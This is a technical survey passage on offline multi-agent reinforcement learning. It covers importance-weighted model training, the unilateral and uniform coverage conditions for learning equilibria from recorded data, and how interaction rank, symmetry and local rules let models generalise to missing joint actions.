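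Their television is on whatever the players do, however, so data from the target strategy would contain just as much static. The remedy is a loss that ignores differences with no effect on payoffs, since matching the distributions would not help. Smith and Wellman's argument therefore holds for a limited model, a short training run or a small dataset, and only if the target strategy encounters static less often than the training strategies do.

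### Reweighting the training loss

If collecting closer data is not an option, one can make the existing data count differently. Multiply the loss on each transition by the weight

w(s, a) = η(s, a) under σ* / η(s, a) under σ

and the average loss over the behavioural data becomes, in expectation, the average loss under the target strategy. Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the method to Shimodaira's work in 2000 and notes its main cost, a higher variance. One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which lowers the variance but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

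In the orchard, each stripped patch gets a weight of 90 and each full patch about 0.1. The last column of the table gives the number of equally weighted transitions that would be as informative as the weighted ones, calculated with a standard formula.

| Weights | Learned number | Squared error under the target strategy | Effective sample size, from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.56 | 10,000 |
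| Square root of the full weights | 0.715 | 0.34 | about 1,700 |
| Full | 0.18 | 0.06 | about 120 |

Full weights are clearly worthwhile here, because 100 stripped patches are enough for a decent estimate. A dataset of 200 transitions would contain only about two stripped patches. The model would learn 0.09 if neither regrew an apple and 0.54 if one did.

Weighting helps when the model has limited capacity, but not when the sample is small. A model that estimates each kind of patch separately would average the same 100 examples whatever their weight. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews earlier results in which weighting is unnecessary if the model class contains the truth and needed if it does not. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems where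 the model class contains the truth, unweighted training is as accurate as any method can be and needs less data than weighted training. Weighting also can't help with a pair that never appears in the data, because there are no examples to weight.

Large neural networks, which most environment models now use, are close to the case where importance weights matter least. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that these weights change what a deep network learns early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues if the network can separate the classes in its training data. L2 regularisation and batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but how much depended on settings unrelated to the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep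 learning*. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) repeats the finding and explains that a sufficiently large model can make the loss on every example small, however that loss is scaled. If a network is large enough to fit the whole dataset, importance weights are therefore mostly useful together with regularisation or early stopping.

### Weights for a target that moves

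The weights depend on the target strategy's reach probabilities, which change as a planner learns. *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with AMPL, a method that updates the model and the strategy in turn. AMPL first trains a model on a fixed dataset in the ordinary way and uses it to improve a strategy. It then estimates the weights for the new strategy, retrains the model with them, and repeats. The method is based on a result related to the simulation lemma, in which the value error depends on a weighted average of the model's errors and on how far the strategy's actions depart from the data. Training the model reduces the weighted average, and a penalty on the strategy limits the departure from the data.

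Estimating the weights is the hard part. Yang and colleagues note that the obvious approach, multiplying the ratios of action probabilities along a whole episode, can have variance that grows exponentially with the episode's length. AMPL instead estimates one ratio per state-action pair, using the fact that the probability of reaching a pair depends on the probabilities of the pairs that lead to it.

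On 16 datasets of simulated mazes, walking robots and a robotic hand, AMPL averaged a normalised score of 83.8, against 61.7 for the best of eight other methods. Some of those methods did much better on particular datasets. A version of AMPL without weights did worse on average in all three groups, most clearly in the mazes, where a good strategy has to join pieces of different recorded routes and so moves far from the data. But that version also trained its model only once, at the start, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of weighting from that of retraining.

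Yang and colleagues' other tests show that the weights are fragile. When they replaced their estimation method with each of three earlier ones, results were generally worse, and in one case the weights drifted towards very small and very large values. Weighting the penalty on the strategy also made results worse, so they left it unweighted. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes that the new strategy stays close to the behavioural one, where weights are least necessary.

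Later work has moved towards learning the weights instead of calculating them from a ratio. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train the environment model to minimise a weighted prediction error, and train a second network to set each transition's weight so that the resulting model gives cautious value estimates. They developed this method after finding that RAMBO, a popular 2022 method that trains the model directly to lower the planner's predicted value, could collapse after small changes to a single setting.

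### Weights for a target that nobody knows

AMPL needs a current target strategy. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, wanted a model that would be accurate for many strategies, none of them known in advance. They illustrate the difficulty with a ball that a controller pushes towards a height of 62.5. The ball's next height is its current height plus the push, with some noise. The controller pushes by about a fifteenth of the remaining distance, so in the data a large push nearly always means that the ball is far below 62.5. If y is the height and a is the push, then y ≈ 62.5 − 15a, and the next height, y + a, is about 62.5 − 14a. The formulas y + a and 62.5 − 14a therefore fit the data almost equally well, but according to the second, pushing harder makes the ball end up lower.

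An ordinary network learned something like the second formula. When Chen and colleagues held the height fixed and varied the push, its predictions moved in the wrong direction. The network received both the height and the push, so nothing was hidden from it. Coverage formally held because the controller's random noise gave every push some chance of occurring, but the pushes that would have distinguished the two formulas were very rare.

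They train the model against an adversary, which selects the strategy under which the model predicts worst. The model then minimises its error under that strategy's distribution. No new data are available, so the practical algorithm, GALILEO, approximates the adversary by reweighting the recorded transitions. Two networks learn to distinguish recorded transitions from those the model generates, and GALILEO gives more weight to transitions on which the two networks differ most. In the ball example, GALILEO was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on data from the original controller, but far more accurate for controllers aiming at distant heights.

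GALILEO's derivation assumes that the behavioural strategy takes every action with positive probability in every state, so the method still needs coverage. GALILEO also gives more weight to transitions with more random outcomes, even if that randomness has no effect on anyone's payoff, as with static on a television.

Dann and colleagues keep the adversary but have it look for errors in value instead of prediction, which removes the incentive to model static. In practice, they approximate the adversary with an agent that is rewarded wherever the model's next-state predictions are wrong and that also collects new data. In five simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the model became less accurate in easy regions. The standard model in this comparison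 had only the original, biased data, so some of the gain comes from better data rather than the adversarial loss.

A further test on a hopping robot better isolates the effect of the weights. Two versions collected data in the same way, but one capped the weights at 3 and the other at 10. The error in the sensitive regions was 0.077 with the cap of 3, 0.119 with the cap of 10, and 0.140 with standard training. Results varied far more between runs with the higher cap, and Dann and colleagues conclude that limiting the weights is necessary for consistent results.

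All of these experiments have a single agent. In a game, the weights multiply across players just as the density ratio does. Suppose four players in some state each take a particular action a third of the time in the data and always take it under the target strategy. Out of 8,100 recorded visits to that state, 100 contain the target joint action, each with a weight of 81, and the other 8,000 have a weight of zero. With eight players, only about one visit would have a nonzero weight. Reweighting recorded games to imitate different opponents has the same limitation.

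## Which strategies must the training data cover?

Under Smith and Wellman's coverage condition, evaluating a known strategy profile requires only data that cover that profile, but finding an equilibrium requires data that cover both the equilibrium and deviations from it.

In 2022, Cui and Du proved that in two-player zero-sum Markov games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it is enough for the data to cover an equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it. The same year, Li and colleagues proved that such data are not enough for their own method, which trains an environment model and then solves the game defined by that model. Both proofs can be right because the two methods treat missing outcomes differently.

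### Three coverage conditions

Cui and Du compare three conditions, which they call forms of "concentration". Single-profile coverage requires the data to cover an equilibrium. Unilateral coverage also requires them to cover every profile in which one player deviates from that equilibrium. Uniform coverage requires them to cover every state-action pair.

Suppose that both players picking on the first day is an equilibrium in the apple-tree game. Equilibrium play reaches two of the game's six state-action pairs: both players picking on the first day, and both picking from a bare tree on the second. Unilateral coverage adds the two pairs in which only one player waits. Uniform coverage adds the remaining two, both players waiting and both picking from a full tree, which neither player can bring about alone.

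The gap between the conditions widens quickly with more actions and players. The table shows the number of joint actions in a single-step game, for an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

| Condition | 2 players, 4 actions each | 10 players, 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Single-profile | 1 | 1 |
| Unilateral | 7 | 41 |
| Uniform | 16 | 9,765,625 |

The conditions can coincide if players randomise at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, both players use every action at equilibrium, so equilibrium play alone covers all nine joint actions. In longer games, a deviation may lead to states that equilibrium play never visits. Unilateral coverage then also requires data from those states, with the other player still following its equilibrium strategy.

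### Covering only the equilibrium is not enough

An agent acting alone needs data on only one good strategy. It can assign the lowest possible value to every strategy the data don't cover, then choose the best of the others. If the data cover an optimal strategy, the agent does no worse by ignoring the strategies that are missing.

Cui and Du use two small games to show why this fails when there is an opponent. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one. The games differ in a single cell, and the data contain every joint action except the one for that cell.

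| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | missing from the data: 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The only equilibrium is (a1, b1) in game 1 and (a2, b2) in game 2. The data cover both profiles, so single-profile coverage holds whichever game is real. But the two games produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however many episodes it has. Cui and Du prove that any algorithm's output has a summed regret of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games. Choosing each player's action with a separate fair coin toss gives exactly 0.25 in both.

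The missing cell is a unilateral deviation from each game's equilibrium. The row player would reach it in game 1 by switching to a2, and the column player would reach it in game 2 by switching to b1. The data include every other deviation, so unilateral coverage fails only because this cell is missing. Cui and Du extend the example to larger games and to games in which the players take turns. They conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage guarantees that an algorithm can find an equilibrium.

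This claim is about guarantees that hold for every game, and some particular games can be solved with less coverage. For example, if no payoff can exceed 1 and the equilibrium gives the row player 1, the row player cannot gain by deviating, so the data need not cover those deviations. Cui and Du also point out that other minimal conditions may exist, because some conditions are neither stronger nor weaker than theirs.

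### Why unilateral coverage can be enough

Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, works backwards from the last step of the game and builds two payoff tables for every state, one for each player. It estimates the value of each joint action from the recorded rewards and transitions, then makes the estimate worse for each player by subtracting a penalty in the maximising player's table and adding one in the minimising player's table. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the joint action appears in the data. The algorithm then finds an equilibrium of each table and gives each player the strategy from their own table.

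With high probability, the penalties are large enough that no table is too optimistic for its owner. The maximising player's strategy therefore guarantees at least the value in its table. That value cannot be far below the true equilibrium value, because the player could also have used its true equilibrium strategy μ* in the table. Against any opponent, μ* would lose at most twice the penalties on the pairs it meets, and the strategy that the algorithm chose does at least as well in the table. This gives:

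equilibrium value − guaranteed value ≤ 2 × expected total penalty when the maximising player follows μ*

In this formula, the opponent may play any strategy, but the maximising player always plays μ*. The bound for the minimising player is symmetric. Both bounds therefore involve only pairs that one player can reach while the other keeps to the equilibrium, and unilateral coverage means that the data includes these pairs. Penalties on pairs that require both players to deviate do not affect either bound, however large they are.

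For a refined version of the algorithm, Cui and Du prove that the summed regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

√(C* × S × A × B × H³ / n)

Here S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, H is the number of steps and n is the number of recorded episodes. C*, the unilateral concentrability, is the largest density ratio over all unilateral deviations from the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, C* is defined by the one that makes it smallest, and the algorithm doesn't have to know that equilibrium. The bound applies once n is at least C*SABH⁴. Halving the regret takes four times as many episodes, and keeping it the same in a game twice as long takes eight times as many.

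C* also shows that data from the equilibrium are a poor choice for finding it. In the two-player game with four actions per player, for each of the seven required joint actions, some unilateral deviation reaches it with certainty. If 94% of the data came from the equilibrium and 1% from each of the six deviations, C* would be 100. Equal shares would give 7, the lowest possible value, so by this measure six-sevenths of the episodes in the best data come from the deviations.

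If the data satisfy uniform coverage, the same algorithm achieves a bound of √(H³/(n × d)), where d is the smallest reach probability of any pair at any step. In turn-based games, the factor AB disappears from the unilateral bound. Both rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Cui and Du left open whether AB could be reduced when players move simultaneously. For games that continue indefinitely and give later rewards less weight, Yan and colleagues answered this with an algorithm that needs data in proportion to A + B, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With ten actions per player, that replaces a factor of 100 with 20.

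### A model that fills in missing outcomes needs more data

Li and colleagues' method has no penalties, and its equilibrium-finding algorithm treats the network's predictions as the rules of the game. In their counterexample, the data satisfy unilateral coverage but lack one outcome. If the network predicts payoffs of (0, 0) or (−1, 1) for that outcome, a strategy profile that is not an equilibrium of the real game becomes an equilibrium of the learned one.

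The same thing happens in the following zero-sum game. The table shows the row player's payoffs, which everyone knows lie between −1 and 1.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | −1 | missing from the data, truly 1 |

The profile (a1, b1) is an equilibrium because the row player would lose 1 by switching to a2 and the column player would gain nothing by switching to b2. The data include both deviations, so unilateral coverage holds. Only a simultaneous change by both players would reach the missing cell.

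Suppose the model predicts −1 for (a2, b2). Then a2 always gives the row player −1 in the learned game, so the row player should choose a1, and the column player can choose either action. A solver may therefore return (a1, b2). In the real game, the row player could gain 1 by switching to a2. A prediction of 0 allows the same mistake. Even 0.5 is too low, because the solver may return a profile in which the column player chooses b2 two-thirds of the time, and the row player could then gain 1/3 by switching to a2.

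A pessimistic solver fills in the cell separately for each player. For the row player it assumes −1, which makes a1 the best choice and guarantees a payoff of 0. For the column player it assumes 1, so always choosing b2 would risk losing 1, while b1 guarantees that the row player gets no more than 0. The solver therefore returns (a1, b1). It might instead have the column player choose b2 up to half the time, which is equally safe and also an equilibrium of the real game.

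The prediction of −1 that misled the ordinary solver is pessimistic for the row player but optimistic for the column player. A single model cannot be pessimistic for both players, because in a zero-sum game whatever is bad for one is good for the other.

A planner therefore needs uniform coverage if it treats every prediction as fact and the predictions for unseen pairs could be anything. This requirement does not come from using an environment model. Yan and colleagues' algorithm also uses one, and unilateral coverage is enough for it. After an unseen joint action, its model gives every next state the same probability and sets the reward to zero, which is obviously wrong. But the algorithm penalizes unseen pairs so heavily that each gets the lowest possible value in one player's table and the highest possible value in the other's, so the invented transitions do not affect the solution.

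Pessimism does not make up for missing data on a unilateral deviation. In Cui and Du's pair of games, a pessimistic row player would assume the missing cell is 0 and choose a1, while a pessimistic column player would assume it is 1 and choose b2. The summed regret of (a1, b2) is 0.5 in both games, twice the regret of choosing actions by coin toss.

But the problem is visible in the pessimistic tables. The row player can guarantee only 0.25, while the column player can hold the row player only to 0.75. The difference, 0.5, is an upper limit on the summed regret, and it can be calculated without knowing the real game. In the game with the missing 1, both values are 0, so the limit is 0 and the solution must be an equilibrium. With a finite sample, the limit holds with high probability.

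### Is uniform coverage really minimal?

Li and colleagues call uniform coverage the minimal condition under which their method converges to an equilibrium. The proof that it is sufficient is straightforward, because if the data cover every pair and the network learns them all correctly, the learned game is the same as the real one. To argue that it is also necessary, they infer from their one counterexample that any missing pair would prevent the method from recovering the equilibrium.

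That inference is too strong. Their next theorem shows that unilateral coverage is enough when the game represented by the data has a unique equilibrium. The proof ends with a game whose dataset is missing one outcome, which violates uniform coverage. The method still finds the right equilibrium, whatever value the network predicts for the missing outcome.

In the original matrix game, the column player is indifferent between b1 and b2, so a wrong prediction can make b2 look safe. If the payoff of (a1, b2) is raised from 0 to 0.5, the column player loses by switching from b1 to b2. The profile (a1, b1) is then the only equilibrium for every possible value of the missing cell, and any solver will find it.

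In games that are not zero-sum, a strict preference for the equilibrium is not enough. Suppose two concert-goers choose between Bach and Stravinsky, and the data cover every outcome except both going to Stravinsky. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium whatever the missing payoffs are, and each would strictly lose by deviating. But if the model predicts the usual payoffs of 2 and 3 for both going to Stravinsky, it adds a second equilibrium. That equilibrium is false if the Stravinsky concert has been cancelled and the true payoffs are −1 each. Li and colleagues' assumption of uniqueness rules out this case, because the covered equilibrium remains an equilibrium however the missing payoffs are filled in, and a solver has no other to return.

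"Minimal" is therefore justified only in a limited sense. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for this method when the data cover all but one pair, but it does not prove that every gap is harmful or that other methods face the same requirement. Cui and Du's broader impossibility result applies to every algorithm, because their two games produce the same data but have different equilibria.

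### Linear games and corrupted data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) place these conditions in a longer ordering in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. They study linear games, in which a list of numerical features describes each pair of a state and a joint action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. Data on one pair can therefore provide information about another, so coverage depends on whether the data vary in the relevant directions of feature space.

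Their weakest sufficient condition, low relative uncertainty, requires the data to vary in every direction in which play varies under some unilateral deviation. If the features are not redundant, unilateral coverage implies this condition with high probability, and this condition implies single-profile coverage. The strongest condition requires the data to vary in every direction of feature space, which implies uniform coverage of the pairs. If the game has a separate parameter for every pair, as in Cui and Du's setting, the five conditions reduce to the original three.

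Nika and colleagues also explain why unilateral coverage is still demanding. Once the second player's strategy is fixed at equilibrium, the condition becomes uniform coverage of the first player's remaining problem, so the data must include everything the first player could do against that strategy, even obviously bad moves.

Uniform coverage also helps when someone may have tampered with the data. Nika and colleagues let an adversary alter a fraction ε of the records. With uniform coverage in feature space, their algorithm keeps the added error proportional to ε without knowing ε. With only low relative uncertainty, no algorithm can succeed without knowing ε. For any algorithm that works on clean data, there are two games and a corrupted dataset such that its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the games with probability at least 1/4. Their algorithms for this case work when ε is known.

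### Games with several players or several equilibria

Work from 2026 applies unilateral coverage beyond two-player zero-sum games. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses it for any number of players and cites earlier proofs that it is necessary and sufficient in general-sum games, where players' interests may partly align. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to players with private information by considering only deviations that are feasible given what each player can see. According to *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026), similar guarantees exist for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends actions and no player gains by disobeying. These guarantees also rely on pessimism combined with data on selected deviations.

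Computation is a separate obstacle. Yan and colleagues report that a follow-up algorithm by Cui and Du can handle general-sum games with many players but is computationally intractable outside the two-player zero-sum case.

The main objection to unilateral coverage is that it depends on an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this problem the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) adds that general-sum games may have many equilibria and that finding even one is thought to be computationally hard. It concludes that the condition is ill-posed in theory and impossible to verify in practice.

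The condition can be well-posed even when a game has many equilibria, because Cui and Du's definition of C* needs only one well-covered equilibrium. The same definition makes sense in a general-sum game. The objection about verification is correct for checks made in advance, but a researcher can still check a candidate equilibrium afterwards. In the matrix game with the missing 1, the data contain every deviation from (a1, b1), which is enough to confirm that it is an equilibrium, but they lack a deviation from (a1, b2), so that profile remains unconfirmed. This check may be impractical in a large game. If it fails for one candidate, another equilibrium may still be well covered.

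When a game has multiple equilibria, the players' payoffs can also depend on which one the data cover. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so the choice doesn't matter to the players there. But in Bach or Stravinsky, who gets 3 and who gets 2 depends on the equilibrium. Data that cover only the Bach equilibrium and its deviations can support only the Bach solution, even though the Stravinsky equilibrium is just as stable.

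*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* defines coverage relative to a known reference strategy instead of the unknown equilibrium. This makes the coverage condition easier to specify, but the method penalises players for moving away from the reference, so in general an equilibrium of the penalised game is not an equilibrium of the original one.

### Demonstrations of an equilibrium omit its threats

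Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that copying players who already follow an equilibrium can fail, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of the transition rule. Their learner sees the players' actions but not their rewards. Li and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that behaviour cloning can easily learn the equilibrium from such recordings, because it only has to copy what the players do.

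An equilibrium often depends on threats that nobody has to carry out. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-state game. Player 2 chooses whether to move from the starting state to a quiet state, where neither player earns anything, or to a contested state, where both players then act. In the contested state, player 1 can earn 1 at player 2's expense by playing correctly. At equilibrium, player 2 therefore always chooses the quiet state, so the recordings never show how player 1 would play in the contested state.

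In a simplified version, player 1 has two actions in the contested state. It gains 1 from one and loses 3 from the other, whatever player 2 does. The standard form of cloning in Freihaut and colleagues' paper chooses at random in states that are absent from the data, so the clone loses 1 there on average. Player 2 can therefore profit by going to the contested state, although it would have lost 1 there against the original player. The clone is exploitable even though it makes no errors on any recorded state. An environment model trained on the same recordings would also have no data on transitions from the contested state.

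The data must therefore cover more than "rational" deviations, which do not lower the deviating player's payoff against the true equilibrium. Freihaut and colleagues prove that in some games, covering only these deviations leaves a regret of at least (H − 1)/60, however much data there is. Cui and Du's condition already requires the data to cover the contested state, because it includes every deviation, profitable or not.

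If the contested state appears occasionally, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to its density ratio. Suppose the recorded players visit it once in 1,000 episodes, while a deviating player can reach it in every episode, so the ratio is 1,000. Distinguishing two versions of the state whose values differ by 0.1 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 visits, and therefore about 100,000 episodes. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also finds that in general games, even a perfect match with the demonstrations does not guarantee an equilibrium.

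The dependence on coverage disappears if the learner can ask the equilibrium players what they would do in any state it visits. An earlier algorithm of this kind needed a number of queries proportional to 1/ε⁸ to bring the regret down to ε. Freihaut and colleagues' newer algorithm, MAIL-WARM, needs a number proportional to 1/ε², which is a million times smaller at ε = 0.1, ignoring other terms. Its bound also grows with the seventh power of the game's length, H, compared with the fourth power for cloning from well-covered data.

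## When can generalisation make up for missing data?

A model can sometimes use the transitions in its data to predict one that is missing. Smith and Wellman give the example of transitions that depend on two hidden variables, each with a fixed list of possible values. If the data include every value of both variables, the model may be able to predict transitions for combinations it has never seen. They add that nobody can guarantee this in general, so they ask for coverage.

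### Familiar values in new combinations

Suppose that two pickers each choose one of ten routes through an orchard. The number of apples they bring home is the sum of one part that depends on the first picker's route and another that depends on the second's. There are 100 combinations of routes, but 19 observations are enough to predict them all. Ten of these pair the first picker's route 1 with each of the second picker's routes, and nine pair the second picker's route 1 with each of the first picker's other routes. For any other combination of routes i and j:

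apples(i, j) = apples(i, 1) + apples(1, j) − apples(1, 1)

If the three numbers on the right are 12, 9 and 5, the pickers will bring home 16 apples. When the observations are noisy, the prediction combines three independent errors, so its variance is three times that of a single observation.

Data that include every route may still not determine the totals for unrecorded combinations. Suppose both pickers use routes 1 to 5 on weekdays and routes 6 to 10 at weekends. The data could then contain 50 of the 100 combinations without determining any of the other 50. Adding 3 to each of the first picker's weekday parts and subtracting 3 from each of the second picker's weekday parts leaves every recorded total unchanged, but raises or lowers every unrecorded total by 3. One observation of a weekday route with a weekend route would determine the other 49 totals.

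The number of unknowns falls by more when there are more players. If ten players have five actions each and the outcome is a sum of one term per player, there are 41 unknown numbers instead of 9,765,625. A single profile and its unilateral deviations make up exactly 41 joint actions, so under this assumption their outcomes determine all the others.

If the assumption is false, the rule can be badly wrong. In the matrix game from the discussion of coverage, where only the payoff for (a2, b2) was missing, the rule predicts −1 + 0 − 0 = −1. The true payoff is 1, and the ordinary solver was misled by the same prediction of −1. The three recorded payoffs cannot reveal this error, because a sum of two parts can fit any three cells of a two-by-two table exactly.

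Another simple rule may give a different value for the same missing payoff. In Cui and Du's pair of games, the three recorded payoffs are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If each payoff is the sum of one number per player, the missing payoff would be 0.5, and if it is the product, 0.375. The actual value is 0 in one game and 1 in the other.

The assumption that a player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action is particularly doubtful. It implies that the player's best action is the same whatever the others do, which leaves little strategic interaction to analyse. The assumption is more plausible for some transitions, such as those of pickers who work in separate parts of an orchard.

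### Interaction rank

A weaker assumption allows players to affect one another, but only in small groups. Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, call the size of these groups the interaction rank. Take a function f(x, y₁, …, y_W), where x is one player's own situation and action, and each y is the situation and action of one of its W co-players. The function has interaction rank K if it is a sum of terms that each depend on x and at most K − 1 of the y's. At rank 2, for example:

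f = g₀(x) + g₁(x, y₁) + g₂(x, y₂) + … + g_W(x, y_W)

At rank 1, a player's reward depends only on its own situation and action. At rank 3, a term can involve two co-players at once, and at rank W + 1 there is no restriction. In a two-player game, rank 2 therefore allows every reward function, so assuming rank 2 could not have filled the missing cell in the matrix game. Zhan and colleagues give examples with more players. In polymatrix games, each reward is a sum of pairwise interactions, so the rank is 2. In network games, a player's reward depends only on its neighbours, so the number of neighbours limits the rank.

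Their Theorem 1 shows how this structure limits the growth of error. It assumes that the co-players act independently of one another given x, both in the training data and under the target. It also limits the density ratio separately for x and for each co-player. This limit is written c here, because it differs from the joint density ratio C, which can be as large as c^(W+1). If the learned function has an average squared error of ε on the training distribution, and both it and the true function have interaction rank K, the error under the target is at most a constant times

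(2W)^(2(K−1)) × c^K × ε

For functions without this structure, the worst case is of order c^(W+1) × ε.

The function is a sum of terms, and the proof splits the error in the same way. At rank 2, each term involves x and one co-player, so any input to a term is at most c² times as likely under the target as in training. The terms are not unique, since adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from another gives the same function. But Zhan and colleagues show that the terms of the true and learned functions can be aligned so that, at rank 2, the squared error of each pairwise term is at most 2ε. The weekday and weekend pickers show why independence matters here. Their choices are correlated, so the recorded totals determine only the sum and leave its parts unknown.

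| Players | Rank K | c | Factor without the assumption | Factor with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 100,000 | 4,096,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | about 10¹⁵ | 38,416 |

With five players and pairwise interactions, the new bound is lower only if c is above 4. Below that, the low-rank assumption leaves the guarantee unchanged, because the general bound still applies. This threshold falls to about 1.2 with 50 players and rises to 64 with five players at rank 3. These values are rough because both bounds omit constants. The theorem is therefore most useful for large shifts, or when many players interact in small groups.

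It also still needs a form of coverage. The limit c is finite only if each player sometimes takes every action that the target strategy uses. Since the players act independently, every combination of those actions then has a positive probability, but the dataset need not contain them all. If 50 players each choose between two actions, there are about 10¹⁵ joint actions, and almost all of them will be missing from any real dataset. A low interaction rank can make up for these missing joint actions.

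Generalisation cannot make up for missing data about an action that a player never takes. *Rank Without an Oracle* proves this with two three-player games in which player 1 always chooses action 0 in the data. In the first game, switching to action 1 would raise player 1's payoff from 0.4 to 0.5. In the second, switching would add another 0.2 whenever player 2 also chooses action 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average payoff would be 0.55. The first game has rank 1 and the second has rank 2, but they produce identical data, so no method can tell them apart more reliably than a coin toss.

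### From predicting rewards to finding equilibria

Zhan and colleagues use this result in an algorithm that finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator's recommendations. For a fixed rank, the amount of data the algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of players instead of exponentially. But at rank 2, their bound for Markov games requires 256 times as much data to halve the largest gain from deviating, while Cui and Du's bound for two-player zero-sum games requires four times as much.

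The result for Markov games also assumes decoupled transitions, meaning that each player's state changes according to only its own state, its own action and public information. Players can affect one another's rewards but not one another's states. Zhan and colleagues mention sensor coverage, autonomous vehicles and robotics as applications. Harvest does not meet the assumption, because an apple that one player picks is no longer there for the other. Under decoupled transitions, the environment model can predict states with a separate single-player model for each player, and interaction rank restricts only the reward predictions. The theory therefore does not cover transitions that depend on several players, which are the main difficulty in many games, and Zhan and colleagues leave more general Markov games to future work.

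Their experiment has a single step and 50 players, each choosing a number between −1 and 1. A player's reward is its number multiplied by the sum of everyone's numbers, scaled down and with some noise. Each product in that reward involves at most two players' actions, so the true rank is 2. All the data come from uniformly random play. The researchers compared three networks for predicting rewards: one with unrestricted access to the joint action, one limited to rank 2 and one to rank 1. Strategies trained with the rank-2 network came closest to equilibrium by a clear margin, and those trained with the rank-1 network did worst. A rank-1 network takes only one player's action as input, so its predictions depend on how the co-players behaved in the data. The unrestricted network could represent the true reward but learned it less well from the same data.

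The researchers knew the right rank because they had designed the reward. Someone with only recordings would have to choose the rank, usually by comparing errors on held-out recordings, which tends to favour ranks that are too low. Suppose a rank-1 model omits an interaction worth 0.2 when players 1 and 2 both choose action 1, which each does independently 10% of the time. The omission adds 0.0004 to the average squared error on recorded play. If player 1 deviates to always choosing action 1, the omission adds 0.004, ten times as much.

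*Rank Without an Oracle* proposes a selection method that accounts for such deviations. It fits a model of each rank, finds the play each model recommends, and estimates every model's error on all of the recommended profiles and the unilateral deviations from them. It makes no choice if any one of these profiles lacks support in the data or if the data are too sparse. In tests on small simulated games, it chose a rank in none of the 61,440 cases where a player had never used one of its actions, and in 92% of the other cases. In a harder test, the true rank was 3 but the method could choose only 1 or 2. Compared with selection by average error on recorded play, it lowered the gain from deviating by about 0.014 on average, in games with payoffs between 0.22 and 0.78, but it did worse in about a quarter of the games. The method also requires the exact probabilities with which the recorded players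 chose their actions, which are rarely available for recordings of strangers.

### Symmetry between players

If players are interchangeable, data about one are also data about the others. Smith and Wellman use this in Harvest. Their model applies the same parameters to every player's observations, and they do not collect new data for a profile that differs from an earlier one only in which player uses which policy. With three policies and two players, they need data for six profiles instead of nine. The model also receives a label for each player, so it can still learn differences between them.

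The table shows how much symmetry and interaction rank reduce the number of unknowns in one player's reward, again with ten players and five actions each.

| Assumption | Unknown numbers | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,765,625 | Nothing |
| Co-players are interchangeable | 3,575 | The reward changes when two co-players swap actions |
| Interaction rank 2 | 185 | The effect of one co-player's action depends on another co-player's action |
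| A separate part for each player | 41 | The effect of one player's action depends on any other player's action |
| Interaction rank 2 and interchangeable co-players | 25 | Either of the observations for these two assumptions |

Symmetry fails if one player moves first, has a better starting position or can do something the others cannot. Even where it holds, it cannot make up for missing data on a joint action that stays the same when the players swap roles. In the apple-tree game, data on the first player waiting alone can be used to predict what happens when the second waits alone, but not what happens when both wait.

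### Local rules

Many environments consist of parts that each respond to only a few things. Suppose there are ten apple trees, each full or bare, and each with its own picker who either waits or picks. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of states and joint actions. If each tree responds only to its own condition and its own picker, its rule has four possible inputs. Four well-chosen transitions can show how every tree responds to all four inputs, if the outcomes are not random.

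*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition under which generalisation can make up for missing data. The data need to cover the inputs of each local rule under the target strategy, but not every combination of those inputs across rules. The model must also have learned the correct rules, and the researchers consider it an open question when recorded data make this possible. They add that the rules can change between regimes, such as free movement and contact between objects, so the condition has to hold within each regime.

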